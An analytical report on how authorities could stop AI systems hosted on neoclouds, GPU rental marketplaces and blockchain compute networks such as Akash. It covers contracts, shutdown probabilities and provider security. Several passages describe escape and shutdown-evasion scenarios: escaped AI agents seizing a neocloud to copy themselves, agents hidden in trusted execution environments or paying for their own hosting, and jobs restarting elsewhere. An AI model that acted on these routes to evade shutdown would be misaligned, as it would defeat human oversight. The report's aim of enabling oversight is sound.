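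AI developers have become very large customers of companies much smaller than CoreWeave. In 2026, Anthropic committed about $45 billion to the British neocloud Nscale and about $35 billion to its American counterpart Lambda, according to GlobalData figures reported in *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure* (Gibson, 2026). With Amazon, Google, CoreWeave and SpaceX, at least six companies now supply Anthropic or have agreed to. An authority that wanted to stop an Anthropic model without Anthropic's help would have to reach every company running it. Six is still a manageable number, and Anthropic itself could stop the model with one decision. The commitments may matter more to the suppliers, because $35 billion is an enormous sum for a company such as Lambda, which is still preparing to go public.

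### When the neocloud's customer is another cloud

Some of the largest neocloud customers rent machines to serve customers of their own, which changes who can stop a job. Microsoft signed a contract with Nebius worth $17.4 billion to $19.4 billion in September 2025, according to TechInformed, and Meta later signed a five-year deal with Nebius worth up to $27 billion. Meta probably uses its machines for its own workloads, but Microsoft may use the servers it rents to serve companies that Nebius does not know about.

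Suppose a neocloud rents a hall of 20,000 GPUs to a hyperscaler, which rents 500 of them to a company whose AI system an authority wants to stop. The neocloud's records list only the hyperscaler as the customer. The neocloud could disconnect the whole hall, but that would also stop unrelated work on the other 19,500 GPUs. It could disconnect only the company's servers if someone identified them, but the hyperscaler might then restart the job on other machines, as it would after a hardware failure, unless told not to. The hyperscaler can close the company's account without stopping other work. The authority should therefore start with the hyperscaler and go to the neocloud only if the hyperscaler refuses or cannot act.

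A small reseller is a weaker starting point. It may know who the user is and take the payment, while the neocloud runs the machines and knows only the reseller. If the reseller is slow to respond, the neocloud can cut off everything the reseller rents, and this harms others less because the reseller rents less. The authority still has to discover that the reseller exists, since an investigator who traces a workload to a server will find the neocloud first, then the reseller, and perhaps another reseller after that.

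The data-center owner can also intervene by cutting the power to a neocloud's equipment. The owner usually cannot see individual accounts, however, so this would cut off every customer using that equipment. Its intervention is therefore useful mainly when the neocloud has lost control of its machines or refuses a lawful order.

A neocloud's contracts determine how freely it can cut off customers. Smaller customers accept published terms like CoreWeave's, which leave suspension largely to the provider, while the largest can negotiate protections like those OpenAI got from CoreWeave in 2025. A neocloud can therefore quickly cut off a small customer it barely knows, but may be unable to cut off the customer that uses most of its machines unless the law compels it to.

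A customer may also choose a neocloud because foreign authorities cannot easily reach it. Some neoclouds sell "sovereign" services, with contractual guarantees that data, operations or management will stay within one country. *Neocloud providers becoming a force in AI cloud market* (Gibson, 2026) quotes Gartner analyst Enrique Castera, who says that such guarantees protect customers from foreign legal claims and access from abroad. A contract cannot override the law of the country where the machines are, so the home government may find it easier to have service cut off when the provider is domestic, while a foreign government would have to ask the home government for help.

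### Customers too large to lose

A neocloud that depends on one tenant may be reluctant to cut it off, even when the contract allows this. In a filing quoted on *Wiki/Primary documents*, CoreWeave warned investors that a limited number of customers provide a substantial part of its revenue and that some of them might not pay. The filing named OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta.

CoreWeave has since become less dependent on any one customer. At the start of 2025, one customer accounted for 85 percent of its backlog, and by the end of the year none accounted for more than 35 percent. But the total backlog grew from about $15 billion to $66.8 billion, so the largest customer's share, worth about $13 billion at the start of the year, could have been worth as much as $23 billion at the end.

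CoreWeave has little room to absorb lost revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, its operating income was $207 million, less than 6 percent of revenue. Its interest costs were $846 million, and its net loss was $709 million. Loan payments, rent and most other costs continue when servers sit idle, so if CoreWeave lost a customer that brought in 6 percent of its revenue and could not replace it, its operating income would fall to about zero. Lenders on about $41.6 billion of its debt have a claim on the whole company, not just on a particular project, so trouble with one large contract could spread to the rest of the business.

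Scarcity is the first of three things that reduce this pressure. While chips are in short supply, a neocloud can quickly rent a terminated customer's machines to someone else, perhaps at a higher price. According to TechInformed, Nebius told shareholders that its available capacity limited the size of its first deal with Meta, in 2025, which suggests that it could have rented out more. Termination would cost a neocloud much more in a glut, when the machines could sit idle for months.

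An authority will seldom need a neocloud to drop a large tenant altogether. It is more likely to want one system stopped, and the tenant can identify that system and has its own reasons to cooperate. A brief interruption doesn't end a contract worth billions of dollars, though it may lead to a dispute over who pays for the lost time. A neocloud that would find it hard to act on its own judgment may welcome a binding order from a court or regulator, because it can then tell its lenders and the tenant that it had no choice.

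Large tenants also bring staff that a neocloud may lack. Hyperscalers have spent years building systems for identity, security and compliance, and Bajarin doubts that neoclouds can match them soon. When Microsoft rents a neocloud's machines to rent out to its own customers, Microsoft's staff deal with abuse by those customers, so the neocloud's staff have to watch only the customers it serves directly. At a small company, those staff may be a few engineers with other duties, and a complaint made on a Saturday night may wait until Monday.

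### When a provider loses control of its machines

In 2026, several people who know the industry warned that many neoclouds have weak security. Jordan Nanos of SemiAnalysis, whose team audits providers' security for its ratings, described significant gaps in an interview summarized in theCUBE's *Jordan Nanos, SemiAnalysis*. His firm had also published some unflattering stories from its tests. On September 1, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence, wrote that "neoclouds have limited cybersecurity". He predicted that AI agents that escape human control would try to take over a neocloud to run more copies of themselves. He urged neoclouds to improve their defenses and asked companies with AI models that are good at security work to help them.

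Those warnings are not fully independent, because Nanos and colleagues say that their own stories prompted Sutskever's message. They describe him as a customer of neoclouds, so he may also have seen problems himself, but his message gave no evidence of them. Neither warning quantifies the security gap between neoclouds and hyperscalers, and the SemiAnalysis ratings combine security with nine other categories. The warnings are still plausible, since neoclouds have grown very fast on borrowed money and compete on how quickly they can deliver capacity. They probably apply least to the few neoclouds that hold most of the capacity, because their large customers can insist on better security.

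Weak security matters for termination because every ordinary way of ending a customer's access depends on the provider alone controlling its machines. Staff close an account or disconnect a server through management software. If an intruder can issue commands through the same software, the provider can't be sure that its own commands will take effect or last. It also can't rely on its records of which machines are running what, and it can't use billing records to find a workload that belongs to no customer.

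The provider can still disconnect the network or cut the power to part of the building without relying on the management software. Doing so stops other customers' work, however, and a neocloud that rents its space may need the data-center owner's help. Staff also have to notice the intrusion first, which might happen within minutes if monitoring is good. A provider with poor monitoring might learn of it from an outsider, as Microsoft learned from a newspaper about the Israeli military unit's use of its cloud.

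A neocloud can have this weakness however willing it is to cooperate. A regulator could have the necessary legal powers and contact details, get a prompt reply, and still fail because the company cannot carry out the order. A regulator that keeps a list of providers would therefore want to know which have tested an emergency shutdown that works without the management software.

### Consolidation and growth

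Many analysts expect the number of neoclouds to fall. GlobalData says few have strong financial backing and the others will have to merge or find a buyer. Its senior analyst Martina Raveni warned that neoclouds may never deliver their backlogs if lenders pull back. In October 2026, The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* questioned how many of these companies the market, and Nvidia, could support. The same month, クラウド Watch's *需要は強いのに売られるネオクラウド 80％超が独立維持は困難との予測も* reported a forecast that more than 80 percent of neoclouds would struggle to remain independent. If all of those disappeared from a list of 323, fewer than 65 would be left, but companies that struggle to stay independent will not necessarily fail.

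Gartner forecasts that neoclouds will have 20 percent of a $267 billion AI cloud market by 2030, or about $53 billion a year. At their third-quarter rates, CoreWeave and Nebius already bring in about $18.6 billion a year, more than a third of that. CoreWeave's backlog and Anthropic's commitments to Nscale and Lambda make the forecast look low, assuming the data centers get built and the customers pay. The comparison is inexact because when a hyperscaler rents machines from a neocloud and resells access to them, both companies earn revenue, and the result depends on whose sales Gartner counts.

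Gartner forecasts revenue, while the others forecast the number of companies, so both could be right. A few large neoclouds could take a fifth of the market while hundreds of small ones are acquired or close. That would help an authority trying to cut off an AI system, because it would have fewer companies to contact and the remaining companies would be more likely to have security staff on duty.

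Consolidation would be gradual. If a neocloud failed, a lender or another cloud company would probably take over its chips, and during a bankruptcy it may be unclear who has the authority to switch them off. After a merger, the buyer may run the two companies' machines on separate management software for some time and inherit customer contracts with different suspension terms. GlobalData expects the pace of consolidation to depend partly on the planned share sales by Nscale and Lambda. If investors buy the shares, other neoclouds will find it easier to raise money and stay independent.

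## Marketplaces that rent out other people's GPUs

Unlike a neocloud, a rental marketplace usually doesn't run the machines it rents out. They may be in a certified data center or under somebody's desk. But all the jobs still go through one company's accounts, and that company can often stop them remotely.

### From a listed machine to a running job

Vast.ai, an American marketplace, accepts hardware ranging from a single gaming PC to a large data center. Hardware owners, called hosts, go through an identity check, sign a hosting agreement, install the company's software and set a price, according to *Turn Idle GPUs Into Revenue*, Vast.ai's page for new hosts.

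Vast.ai then tests the machine automatically. It measures speed on typical AI work, checks the network connection, and keeps a reliability score that rises the longer the machine stays online. Machines that pass become "verified", which helps them attract renters. They can lose that status if they develop faults, the owner uses them for anything besides renting them out, or Vast.ai detects abuse.

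On Vast.ai, a renter adds credit to an account, searches the offers and picks one. Vast.ai's software then starts a container on the host's machine. The container holds a program and everything it needs, and runs separately from the machine's other software. The renter connects directly to the host's machine over the internet. Vast.ai bills by the second, keeps a commission and pays the host the rest.

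Salad, a marketplace based in Utah, specializes in gaming PCs, which sit idle for an average of 22 hours a day, according to Salad's *SCE Architectural Overview*. Owners install a Windows program that requests work when the PC is idle. Renters specify a type of GPU and how many copies of a container they want, and Salad chooses the PCs and starts the copies. If an owner comes back to play a game, the copy on that PC stops and Salad automatically starts a replacement on another.

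### Single machines and whole clusters

Other platforms mostly sell blocks of data-center hardware, and some companies also offer machines owned by individuals. Runpod has a "Secure Cloud" in professional data centers and a "Community Cloud" of individual providers that it has vetted. The Community Cloud no longer accepts new hosts, but existing hosts can stay, according to Runpod's *Community Cloud host program*.

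SF Compute, in San Francisco, runs a market for time on eight-GPU servers. Buyers name the most they will pay, sellers name the least they will accept, and software matches them. A customer that has reserved too much time can resell some of it, which stops its jobs on that time. SF Compute's *Orders* guarantees at least five minutes' notice when a customer sells time this way. Customers can also buy "callable" time, which others may buy from them at a preset price with at most a minute's warning. Because SF Compute's software already stops jobs as a routine part of trading, the company would not need new tools to do so in an emergency.

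A gaming PC could not meet SF Compute's hardware standards. The company requires a very fast network between servers and a 48-hour stress test, according to its *Instance types*. It has also become partly a neocloud, since by August 2026 it was building data centers and clusters itself, according to its *Supercomputers you can sublease*.

Fluence started auctioning data-center clusters in August 2026, according to a company press release carried by Fortune (2026). Nvidia also has a marketplace, but it works more like a broker. According to NVIDIA's *Reserve large-scale GPU capacity for AI workloads*, buyers sign in through their employer and request capacity, and one of Nvidia's cloud partners accepts or rejects the request before the contract is final. The partner runs the machines, so an authority would probably have to go to the partner to stop a job.

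### Size, hardware and prices

Nearly all the figures for the size of these marketplaces come from the operators.

| Platform | Main hardware | Size, according to the operator | Largest connected block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vast.ai | Gaming PCs to data-center servers | Over 20,000 GPUs | Usually one machine; clusters on request |
| Salad | Gaming PCs | Over 60,000 GPUs active daily | One PC |
| Fluence | Data-center clusters | Over 6,000 GPUs | 1,024 GPUs |
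| SF Compute | Data-center clusters | Contracts for up to thousands of eight-GPU servers | Over 1,000 GPUs (in 2024) |

The figure for Vast.ai comes from its home page, *Rent GPUs*. In March 2026, the company reported in *Vast.ai Named Among Fastest Growing Vendors by Ramp and Brex* that it had nearly 20,000 GPUs in 5,000 machines belonging to over 1,000 hosts, or about four GPUs per machine and twenty per host. The research firm Sacra gives a similar number of GPUs, over 17,000, but only 350 hosts. Its figures are undated and may be older.

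Salad's descriptions of its own size vary widely. Its *Service Performance and Reliability Overview*, from May 2026, puts the network at tens of thousands of machines, 50 to 60 percent of them in the United States and Canada. Elsewhere Salad claims "millions" of devices, which may include every PC that has ever joined. The daily figure of 60,000, which Tom's Hardware repeats in *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks*, is a better guide to how many machines a renter could use.

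A marketplace that lists other companies' stock can advertise GPUs that are already in use, and several marketplaces may list the same ones, so a large listing can overstate how many GPUs are available to rent. GPU.net advertised 121,000 GPUs from 42 providers, but when Nanos, Nishball and Patel (*GPU.net*) tried to rent its fastest H100s and its H200s, every attempt ended in a booking error. They eventually got one H100 of a slower type and a machine with two L40S chips.

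Prices and open offers are easier to check independently. overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices* collects them daily from Vast.ai and Runpod. On November 14, 2026, it showed the following typical prices:

| Chip | Typical price per GPU-hour | Open offers |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 (gaming card) | $0.20 | 30 |
| RTX 5090 (gaming card) | $0.67 | 39 |
| H100 SXM | $2.84 | 4 |
| H200 | $4.61 | 13 |
| B200 | $11.26 | 9 |

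The marketplace H100 price is close to what neocloud customers were paying. In mid-October, an index of neocloud transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). But the marketplace figure is based on only four offers, so one host changing its price could move it noticeably.

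Very little of the best hardware was available. overfeed.news showed 52 open offers across all versions of the H100, H200, B200, B300 and GB200. If each offer were a full eight-GPU server, that would be 416 GPUs, but the real number was probably lower because hosts can split a server into several offers.

The total listed capacity is also small compared with the computing power outside the hyperscalers. Vast.ai, Salad and Fluence together would have about 55,000 H100-equivalents, or 1 percent of the 5.8 million outside the hyperscalers at the end of 2025, if each GPU counts as one H100-equivalent on Vast.ai, a third of one on Salad and 2.5 on Fluence. The Salad figure is roughly right for an RTX 4090 but too high for many older cards, and the Fluence figure assumes that all its GPUs are of the newest type. Adding all of GPU.net's claimed GPUs, at one H100-equivalent each, would bring the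 share to 3 percent.

These totals leave out Runpod and SF Compute, but they overstate the new capacity that marketplaces add, because some of the hardware belongs to data centers that Epoch AI has already counted. The gaming cards, however, are not included in the 5.8 million.

Marketplaces make a bigger difference to the number of GPU owners. SemiAnalysis lists 323 GPU clouds, and Vast.ai alone has about three times that many hosts.

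### Who can end a job

At least five kinds of company or person may be able to stop a job on a marketplace, or at least isolate it.

| Party | What it can do | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Switch off the machine or stop the container | Chip use and network traffic; sometimes the renter's files |
| Marketplace operator | Close the account and stop its containers | The account, its payments and the machines it rents |
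| Payment company | Refuse further payments | Who paid, when and how much |
| Data center | Cut power or the network connection | The host's equipment and its power use |
| Internet provider | Disconnect the line | Addresses and the amount of traffic |

**The host** can act fastest, but only on its own machines. If a PC owner shuts down a Salad job, Salad treats it as an ordinary interruption and moves the job to another PC. Vast.ai's basic service doesn't move jobs this way, but the company also sells a service that adds and removes machines automatically. Hosts have reasons not to interfere, since interruptions lower their reliability scores and Vast.ai expects them to schedule maintenance around active rentals.

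Some hosts could probably look at what a renter is doing. *Our Commitment to Security and Compliance* says Vast.ai's hosts have "limited incentive" to do so because they would risk their reputation and verified status. That risk may discourage hosts from looking, but it isn't a technical barrier. Salad says that PC owners cannot see the contents of a container. The company keeps the software encrypted until it runs, but the PC has to decrypt the software to run it.

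**The marketplace operator** is the only party that can reach all of a customer's jobs on the platform at once. Salad can also see quite a lot, since it stores a copy of the customer's container, collects the program's logs and routes incoming requests through its own gateway. It monitors the PCs for intrusions and says that, after a security violation, it immediately shuts down the workload and bans the PC's owner. Vast.ai probably sees less, because renters connect directly to the host. Runpod can suspend or terminate accounts under its terms, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' contracts.

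**A payment company** knows who is paying, but not which machine they are renting or what job they are running. Nanos, Nishball and Patel found in *Vast.ai* that the marketplace accepted payment through Stripe, Coinbase and Crypto.com, so no single payment company controls all of its income. Cutting off payment is also a slow way to stop a job, because customers pay in advance. Vast.ai suspends a job when the customer's credit runs out, according to Rhumb (2026), a software review site.

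**The data center and the internet provider** cannot single out one renter, just as a neocloud's landlord cannot. A PC at home isn't in a data center, and its internet provider can disconnect it only by disconnecting the whole household. The chip may keep calculating after that, but nobody can send it requests or receive its results.

### One company and thousands of owners

An authority trying to reach the machines on Vast.ai can go to one company that already has software on all of them, instead of finding more than 1,000 owners. A marketplace helps the authority even more in the case of Salad, whose PCs were in 156 countries during one sampled month. An American court has little direct power over a PC owner abroad, but Salad can stop a container on that owner's PC from Utah.

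A single marketplace could make a complete shutdown much more likely. In the earlier example, 4,000 chips were spread across fifty providers, each with a 95 percent chance of acting in time, so the chance that all fifty would do so was about 8 percent. If all fifty rented out their chips through one marketplace whose operator also had a 95 percent chance of acting in time, the chance of stopping everything would rise to 95 percent. On average, 200 chips would stay on in both cases, but with the marketplace there would be a 5 percent chance that all 4,000 keep running. An authority trying to stop every copy of a finished model should still much prefer the marketplace, because a few leftover providers could keep some copies going.

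Operators also know where much of the hardware is. Vast.ai maps the locations of the GPUs it lists and updates its figures on supply, demand and prices every five minutes, according to *GPU Market Metrics*. Regulators have no comparable data on small GPU owners in general.

But a marketplace controls only the jobs placed through it, not the hardware they run on. If Vast.ai expels a host, the host keeps its GPUs and can offer them elsewhere. Runpod's community providers are often the same operators that supply Vast.ai, according to *The Two-Product Model*, a chapter in an individual's guide to Runpod. Vast.ai requires verified machines to do no other work, which makes it hard to offer one machine on two platforms at once, but a host with twenty servers can divide them between platforms. Closing a customer's account on one marketplace also doesn't stop that customer's jobs on another, and the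 second operator may not know about the problem unless the first one warns it.

Operators know some of their hosts much better than others. Vast.ai collects documents on identity, ownership and source of funds for its data-center partners, but it checks only the identity of ordinary hosts. Renters usually learn even less. Vast.ai shows them little more than the host's country, and Runpod's customers complained to SemiAnalysis about a similar lack of information. The operator can still act because it has its own records. But the limited information available to renters could slow down an investigator who starts with a machine, who would first have to find the host and then learn which marketplace had sent the job.

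Knowing who the renters are is harder, partly because there are so many. More than 19,000 people signed up for Vast.ai in February 2026, compared with about 700 a year earlier. The company's revenue had only just passed $1 million a month, which doesn't pay for many staff to check new accounts or answer emergency calls at night. How much the company has to find out about its renters depends on customer-identification law.

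Some of the larger marketplaces are moving toward professional hosts, who are easier to identify. Runpod has closed its community tier to newcomers, Vast.ai gives data centers more prominent listings, and Salad now rents out data-center GPUs on contract, according to Salad's *The orchestration cloud*. But new companies are still trying to sign up home PCs. Tom's Hardware reported in September 2026 that two of these companies, Far Labs and Evolving Edge, planned to run small open-source models on idle consumer machines.

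Far Labs' system would divide a model among several PCs, so no owner would have the whole model to stop or inspect. A central program would assign the pieces and combine their outputs. If Far Labs switched off that program, the PCs would keep running, but their separate results would be of little use.

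## Blockchain-based compute networks

Every job on Vast.ai goes through accounts that one company controls. On a decentralized compute network, a blockchain takes that company's place. On Akash, a network that launched in 2020, nobody can close a renter's account across the whole network, but each GPU owner can stop jobs on its own machines.

### From an order to a running container

A renter on Akash first writes a file that describes the containers to run, the hardware they need and the highest price the renter will pay. According to Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle*, the renter then sends a request to the blockchain with a deposit of at least about 5 ACT, a credit worth about a dollar per unit. Renters get ACT by exchanging AKT, the network's cryptocurrency, or by paying with a credit card on Akash's website. The request opens an order that lasts about five minutes.

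GPU owners, called providers, run software that monitors the blockchain for new orders. According to Akash Network's *Provider Service Overview*, the software compares each order with the provider's free hardware, reserves what the job would need, calculates a price and submits a bid. Each bid requires a deposit, which the provider gets back when the bid closes.

Bids usually arrive within two minutes. The renter accepts one, and the blockchain records a lease with the price and the blockchain addresses of the provider and the renter. These addresses are long strings of characters that don't include anyone's name. The renter then sends detailed instructions directly to the provider over the internet. The provider's software downloads the containers and starts them on the provider's own servers rather than on the blockchain, typically in under a minute.

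The blockchain holds the renter's deposit in escrow and pays the provider a small amount with each new block of transactions, about every six seconds. At 0.01 ACT per block, a job costs 6 ACT an hour or 144 ACT a day, so a deposit of about 1,000 ACT lasts a week. If an authority could only prevent the renter from adding money, it might have to wait that long for the job to stop.

### Ending a lease

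A lease ends when the renter closes it, the deposit runs out or the provider closes it. The provider closes a lease by sending the blockchain a command that identifies the lease and gives a reason. Akash Network's *Lease Management* lists four reasons: instability, planned decommissioning, a renter who never sent instructions, and "unspecified". The list doesn't include abuse or a court order, so a provider acting for an authority would presumably choose "unspecified".

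Until June 2026, a provider on Akash Network could always close a lease immediately. *Resource Reclamation* lets renters require between one hour and 30 days' notice, and providers that offer less cannot bid on those orders. If a lease includes a notice period, the provider must announce the closure first, and the blockchain rejects any attempt to close the lease before the period ends. The renter keeps paying during that time and can leave whenever they want. The rule gives renters time to move their work before a provider repairs or retires a machine, but it makes no exception for emergencies or legal orders.

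The notice period applies to the lease record, but the provider still controls the server. A provider under a court order could stop the container through its own management software or unplug the machine, and the blockchain could not restart either. Akash Network tells providers to compare lease records with the workloads on their servers, because a lease can be active on the blockchain while its workload is failing. Without a binding order, a provider might still hesitate to stop a job early, because doing so would risk its income and reputation.

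When a provider closes a lease, Akash pauses that part of the renter's deployment, and the renter has to reopen the bidding.

### Who controls each part

Akash decentralizes the matching, the payments and the rules. People and companies still own the machines, run the main website and look for customers.

| Part of the service | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Matching and lease records | Software running on the many computers that maintain the blockchain |
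| Payment | The same software, with a card processor for customers who pay by card |
| Rule changes | Holders of the AKT token, by vote |
| Main website | A development team that applies to the network for funding |
| Sales to large customers | Overclock Labs, a company |
| Servers | About 60 providers |
| Buildings, power and internet lines | The providers or their suppliers |

Token holders can change the network's rules by vote, but not quickly. TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value*, a summary of a report by research firm Messari, describes a major upgrade in March 2026. Voting ran from March 6 to March 13, with 99.7 percent in favor, and the upgrade took effect on March 23. Token holders could use the same procedure to add an emergency exception to the notice rule, but 17 days is too long to stop a particular job. Individuals also have influence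 beyond their votes. The Block's *Akash Network to deprecate its Cosmos chain, begin search for new network* reports that in October 2025 Akash's founder, Greg Osuri, announced that the project would abandon its own blockchain and look for another.

The website is the main way to start jobs on Akash. Akash Network's *Client Engineering* (2026) describes one version for people who manage their own cryptocurrency and another for customers who want a managed service. A managed service probably means some company holds the customer's account and could close it. Taking down the website wouldn't stop jobs already running, and renters could still place orders with command-line software.

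Overclock Labs has a larger role in Akash Network than the word "decentralized" suggests. In early 2026, it asked the network's treasury to pay for 120 data-center GPUs for a year: 64 H200s, 32 A100s and 24 H100s. The request, in Akash Network's *PIP3.5*, also lists 32 other GPUs that the company had arranged through an earlier program. According to Akash Network's *PIP Spot and Reservation Revenue Share Proposal* (2026), Overclock Labs finds customers for the treasury-funded GPUs and collects the revenue from their leases. The company proposed keeping 10 percent of revenue from ordinary rentals and 30 percent from reservations. A company that collects the revenue may well be able to close the leases too, or at least knows who can. In November, Overclock Labs announced contracts for future GPU capacity in *Akash Unveils Akash Forwards, Bringing Commodity-Style Forward Trading to AI Compute*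 (2026).

Providers are usually easier to find than renters. Akash Network's *Providers & Leases* describes them as data centers and infrastructure operators, which can publish their region, city and data center. A job's web address normally includes the provider's domain name, so an investigator who has the address can often find the provider without anyone's help. The published details may be wrong, but some providers have been audited. To pass, they must use a domain they control and be reachable on the chat service Discord, according to Akash Network's *Provider Audit*.

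Providers may become harder to find. In February 2026, Akash began giving individuals early access to Homenode, which lets them rent out gaming and workstation GPUs from home. If more home machines became available, an authority would have more people to contact.

### How other networks differ

**Render**, which has operated since 2017, began by renting out GPUs to produce computer graphics and later moved into AI.

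**io.net** gathers GPUs from many suppliers. At one point its listings included hardware from Render and Akash, according to Decentralised.co's *Decentralised Compute*, a survey from around the end of 2024. An io.net customer's job could therefore run on an Akash provider's server. As with a neocloud and its resellers, the company that knows the customer may not be the one that runs the machine.

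**Aethir** supplies data-center GPUs for AI and cloud computing. The newsletter Own Your Mind contrasts Aethir's closed product with Akash's open base software. A company usually manages the customers of a closed product, so Aethir may be more like a marketplace such as Vast.ai than its use of a blockchain suggests.

**Nosana** is a GPU marketplace that focuses on running trained models. **Golem**, one of the oldest networks, rents out computers for general tasks as well as AI.

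Unlike these networks, **Bittensor** consists of many separate competitions, in which some participants earn tokens for performing a task, such as answering questions with an AI model, and others score their work. Some AI training projects also run on it. Users of these services don't necessarily choose a machine or know who operates it. Participants can rent their hardware from cloud companies, which might therefore host part of Bittensor without knowing it.

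### Claimed GPUs and paid work

Akash's size is fairly easy to check because it publishes its capacity and records its leases on a public blockchain. In June 2026, it had 61 active providers and 249 GPUs, of which 119 (48 percent) were in use, according to data from Akash's console in indiebuidl's *Akash Network AKT* (2026). Even if each GPU counted as one H100-equivalent, the network would have about one 23,000th of the 5.8 million H100-equivalents outside the hyperscalers at the end of 2025.

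Usage was lower earlier in the year. TokenPost reports that renters used an average of 84 GPUs in the first quarter, and gives a capacity of 334 and a utilization rate of 33.7 percent. These figures are inconsistent, since 84 is only 25 percent of 334. The capacity was probably about 250, as it was in June, because 84 is about 34 percent of 250 and 334 is the sum of 84 and 250.

Renters paid $253,250 for leases on Akash in the first quarter of 2026, 45 percent less than in the previous quarter. In the third quarter, CoreWeave earned that much about every nine minutes. Akash isn't unusually small for a network of this kind. Livepeer, a decentralized video-processing network, had record fees of $257,300 in the first quarter, according to its *Real-time AI Video Drives Q1 ATHs* (2026).

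Akash's revenue has since recovered. Between February and May, daily revenue rose from $2,297 to $4,950, and utilization of the treasury-funded GPUs rose from 59 to 72 percent, according to Akash Network. Overclock Labs credits its own sales work for the growth. The 152 GPUs in its two programs would have made up 61 percent of the network's total in June if all of them had been online.

Much of the hardware on Akash Network was there because the network subsidized it. Akash's *Provider Incentive Pilot 3*, from September 2025, lists commitments of about $10.3 million for 808 GPUs. *Akash Network* (Javed, 2026) reports that renters had spent only a little over $5 million in the network's whole history by the end of March 2026. Overclock Labs warned that GPUs would leave when their contracts expired unless the treasury paid to keep them. An authority concerned about Akash should therefore look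 at who funds the hardware as well as who owns it.

A network can also list GPUs that customers struggle to rent. In *Akash Network*, Nanos, Nishball and Patel describe trying to rent an H100, an H200 and several other cards. They waited hours for a bid on an RTX 4090, received none, and concluded that Akash was "basically not ready for any workloads". The test was small, and an order can also get no bids because the customer offered too little. At least some customers did succeed, since on average more than half of the treasury's H100s and H200s were rented for most of 2025.

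io.net's claims are much larger and harder to check. TXID reports that it claimed over 300,000 verified GPUs in early 2026 but disclosed little about how many were in use. Decentralised.co gave the same number more than a year earlier, along with daily earnings of a little over $25,000. At 20 cents an hour, a typical marketplace price for an RTX 3090 in November 2026, $25,000 would pay for about 5,200 cards running all day, or less than 2 percent of the claimed total. Prices were different in 2024, but for renters to have kept all 300,000 busy, the average price would have had to be about a third of a cent per hour.

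Inflated counts have several causes. Networks often reward people with tokens for connecting hardware, which is a reason to fake it. In April 2024, io.net found fake GPUs among the machines connected for rewards and introduced stricter tests. Two networks can also count the same GPU, which could have happened when io.net listed hardware from Akash and Render. Some totals are cumulative. Overclock Labs says its programs have brought over 1,100 high-end GPUs to Akash, more than four times as many as the whole network had in June 2026.

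Even real, working GPUs may be doing nothing useful, because token rewards can apparently attract a lot of hardware without attracting customers for it. Pearl, a cryptocurrency network that its supporters promote as combining mining with AI, had computing power equal to about 320,000 RTX 3090s in June 2026. At roughly seven RTX 3090s per H100, that is about 46,000 H100-equivalents, far more than Akash has ever offered. Uko (2026), in *AI cryptomining network's 320,000 RTX 3090-class GPUs allegedly burn 112 megawatts*, reports on a study that found the network's GPUs were multiplying random numbers. Pearl doesn't check whether the work comes from real AI training or inference.

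### The accountability gap and the incapacitation gap

Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, argue that AI laws assume there is somebody who can receive an order and carry it out. They divide an AI system into six layers:

1. the model's parameters
2. its training
3. its computing power
4. the software that turns the model into an agent
5. the agent's identity
6. its ownership

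They argue that partial decentralization in several layers can add up to a "governance vacuum", even if no layer is fully decentralized. This vacuum can be an accountability gap, where nobody can identify a responsible party, or an incapacitation gap, where the responsible party is known but cannot stop the system. In their view, either gap is enough to defeat ordinary regulation.

An Akash renter who pays in cryptocurrency may be known only by a blockchain address, so an authority could struggle to identify and prosecute the person responsible for a harmful job. But stopping the job doesn't require the renter's name if the authority can find the provider. Akash's lease records are public, so an investigator who has a renter's address can look up its active leases and the provider for each without asking any company for customer records. The records don't show what the same person is running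 under other addresses or on other networks.

Hu and Rong illustrate the incapacitation gap with Tornado Cash, a program on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes users' cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. In 2024, a Dutch court sentenced its co-founder, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison, but the program kept running. Tornado Cash is a poor comparison for a job on Akash. Every computer that runs a full Ethereum node keeps a copy of the program, so shutting down a few of these computers doesn't stop it. A container on Akash runs on one provider's servers and stops when that provider turns them off.

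Outside pressure made even Tornado Cash less useful, although the program kept running. Studies that Hu and Rong cite found that sanctions sharply reduced the amount of money passing through it, because other companies stopped dealing with it.

Some hardware can hide what a job is doing from the provider by running it in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that conceals programs and data even from the computer's administrator. Akash was completing support for this protection in the second quarter of 2026, according to Akash Network's *AEP Support Services* (2026). Hu and Rong argue that an agent in such an environment, with its own cryptocurrency and rules that nobody can change, would have no kill switch. They also describe AI agents that pay for their own hosting, so they can't be stopped by cutting off their funding. The people who launched such an agent may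 be unable to stop it, but whoever runs the server can still turn it off without seeing inside. It may be harder, however, for the operator to tell which job is harmful.

Hu and Rong's better argument is that the service may continue or restart elsewhere if one provider ends a lease. They compare this with Bitcoin mining, which moved to other countries after China banned it in 2021. On this view, the incapacitation gap is about the whole service, so a provider's ability to stop one job doesn't close it.

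The size of that gap depends on how many providers an authority can reach and how much hardware is free. In June 2026, Akash had 61 providers and 130 idle GPUs. If each provider had a 95 percent chance of acting in time, as in the earlier examples, the chance that all 61 would do so is about 4 percent, and on average about three would fail. If Akash's GPUs were spread evenly, three providers would have about 12, fewer than the few dozen that one copy of a large model might need. Smaller models need less, and some providers have much more hardware than others. For a large model, though, hardware outside Akash matters far more than hardware that unresponsive Akash providers might leave running.

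Hu and Rong propose building rules into the networks, such as limits on how much hardware an agent can use or requirements to disclose certain information. They say such rules must be legitimate, transparent and open to challenge, and must not give their designers arbitrary power. Akash's notice period shows that built-in rules can also hinder termination. Token holders could add an emergency exception, but they would have to decide who could use it. An exception that let one party stop any job would also give attackers a new target.

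### The no-off problem

*Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, a 2024 position paper by Long, considers a more decentralized arrangement than Akash's. A model would be split across many independently controlled computers, which could join or leave over time, instead of running on one provider's machines. The no-off problem is that no single party could then stop the model. Long argues that this arrangement would still reduce the risks from the most advanced AI models, partly because it would let people govern them in new ways.

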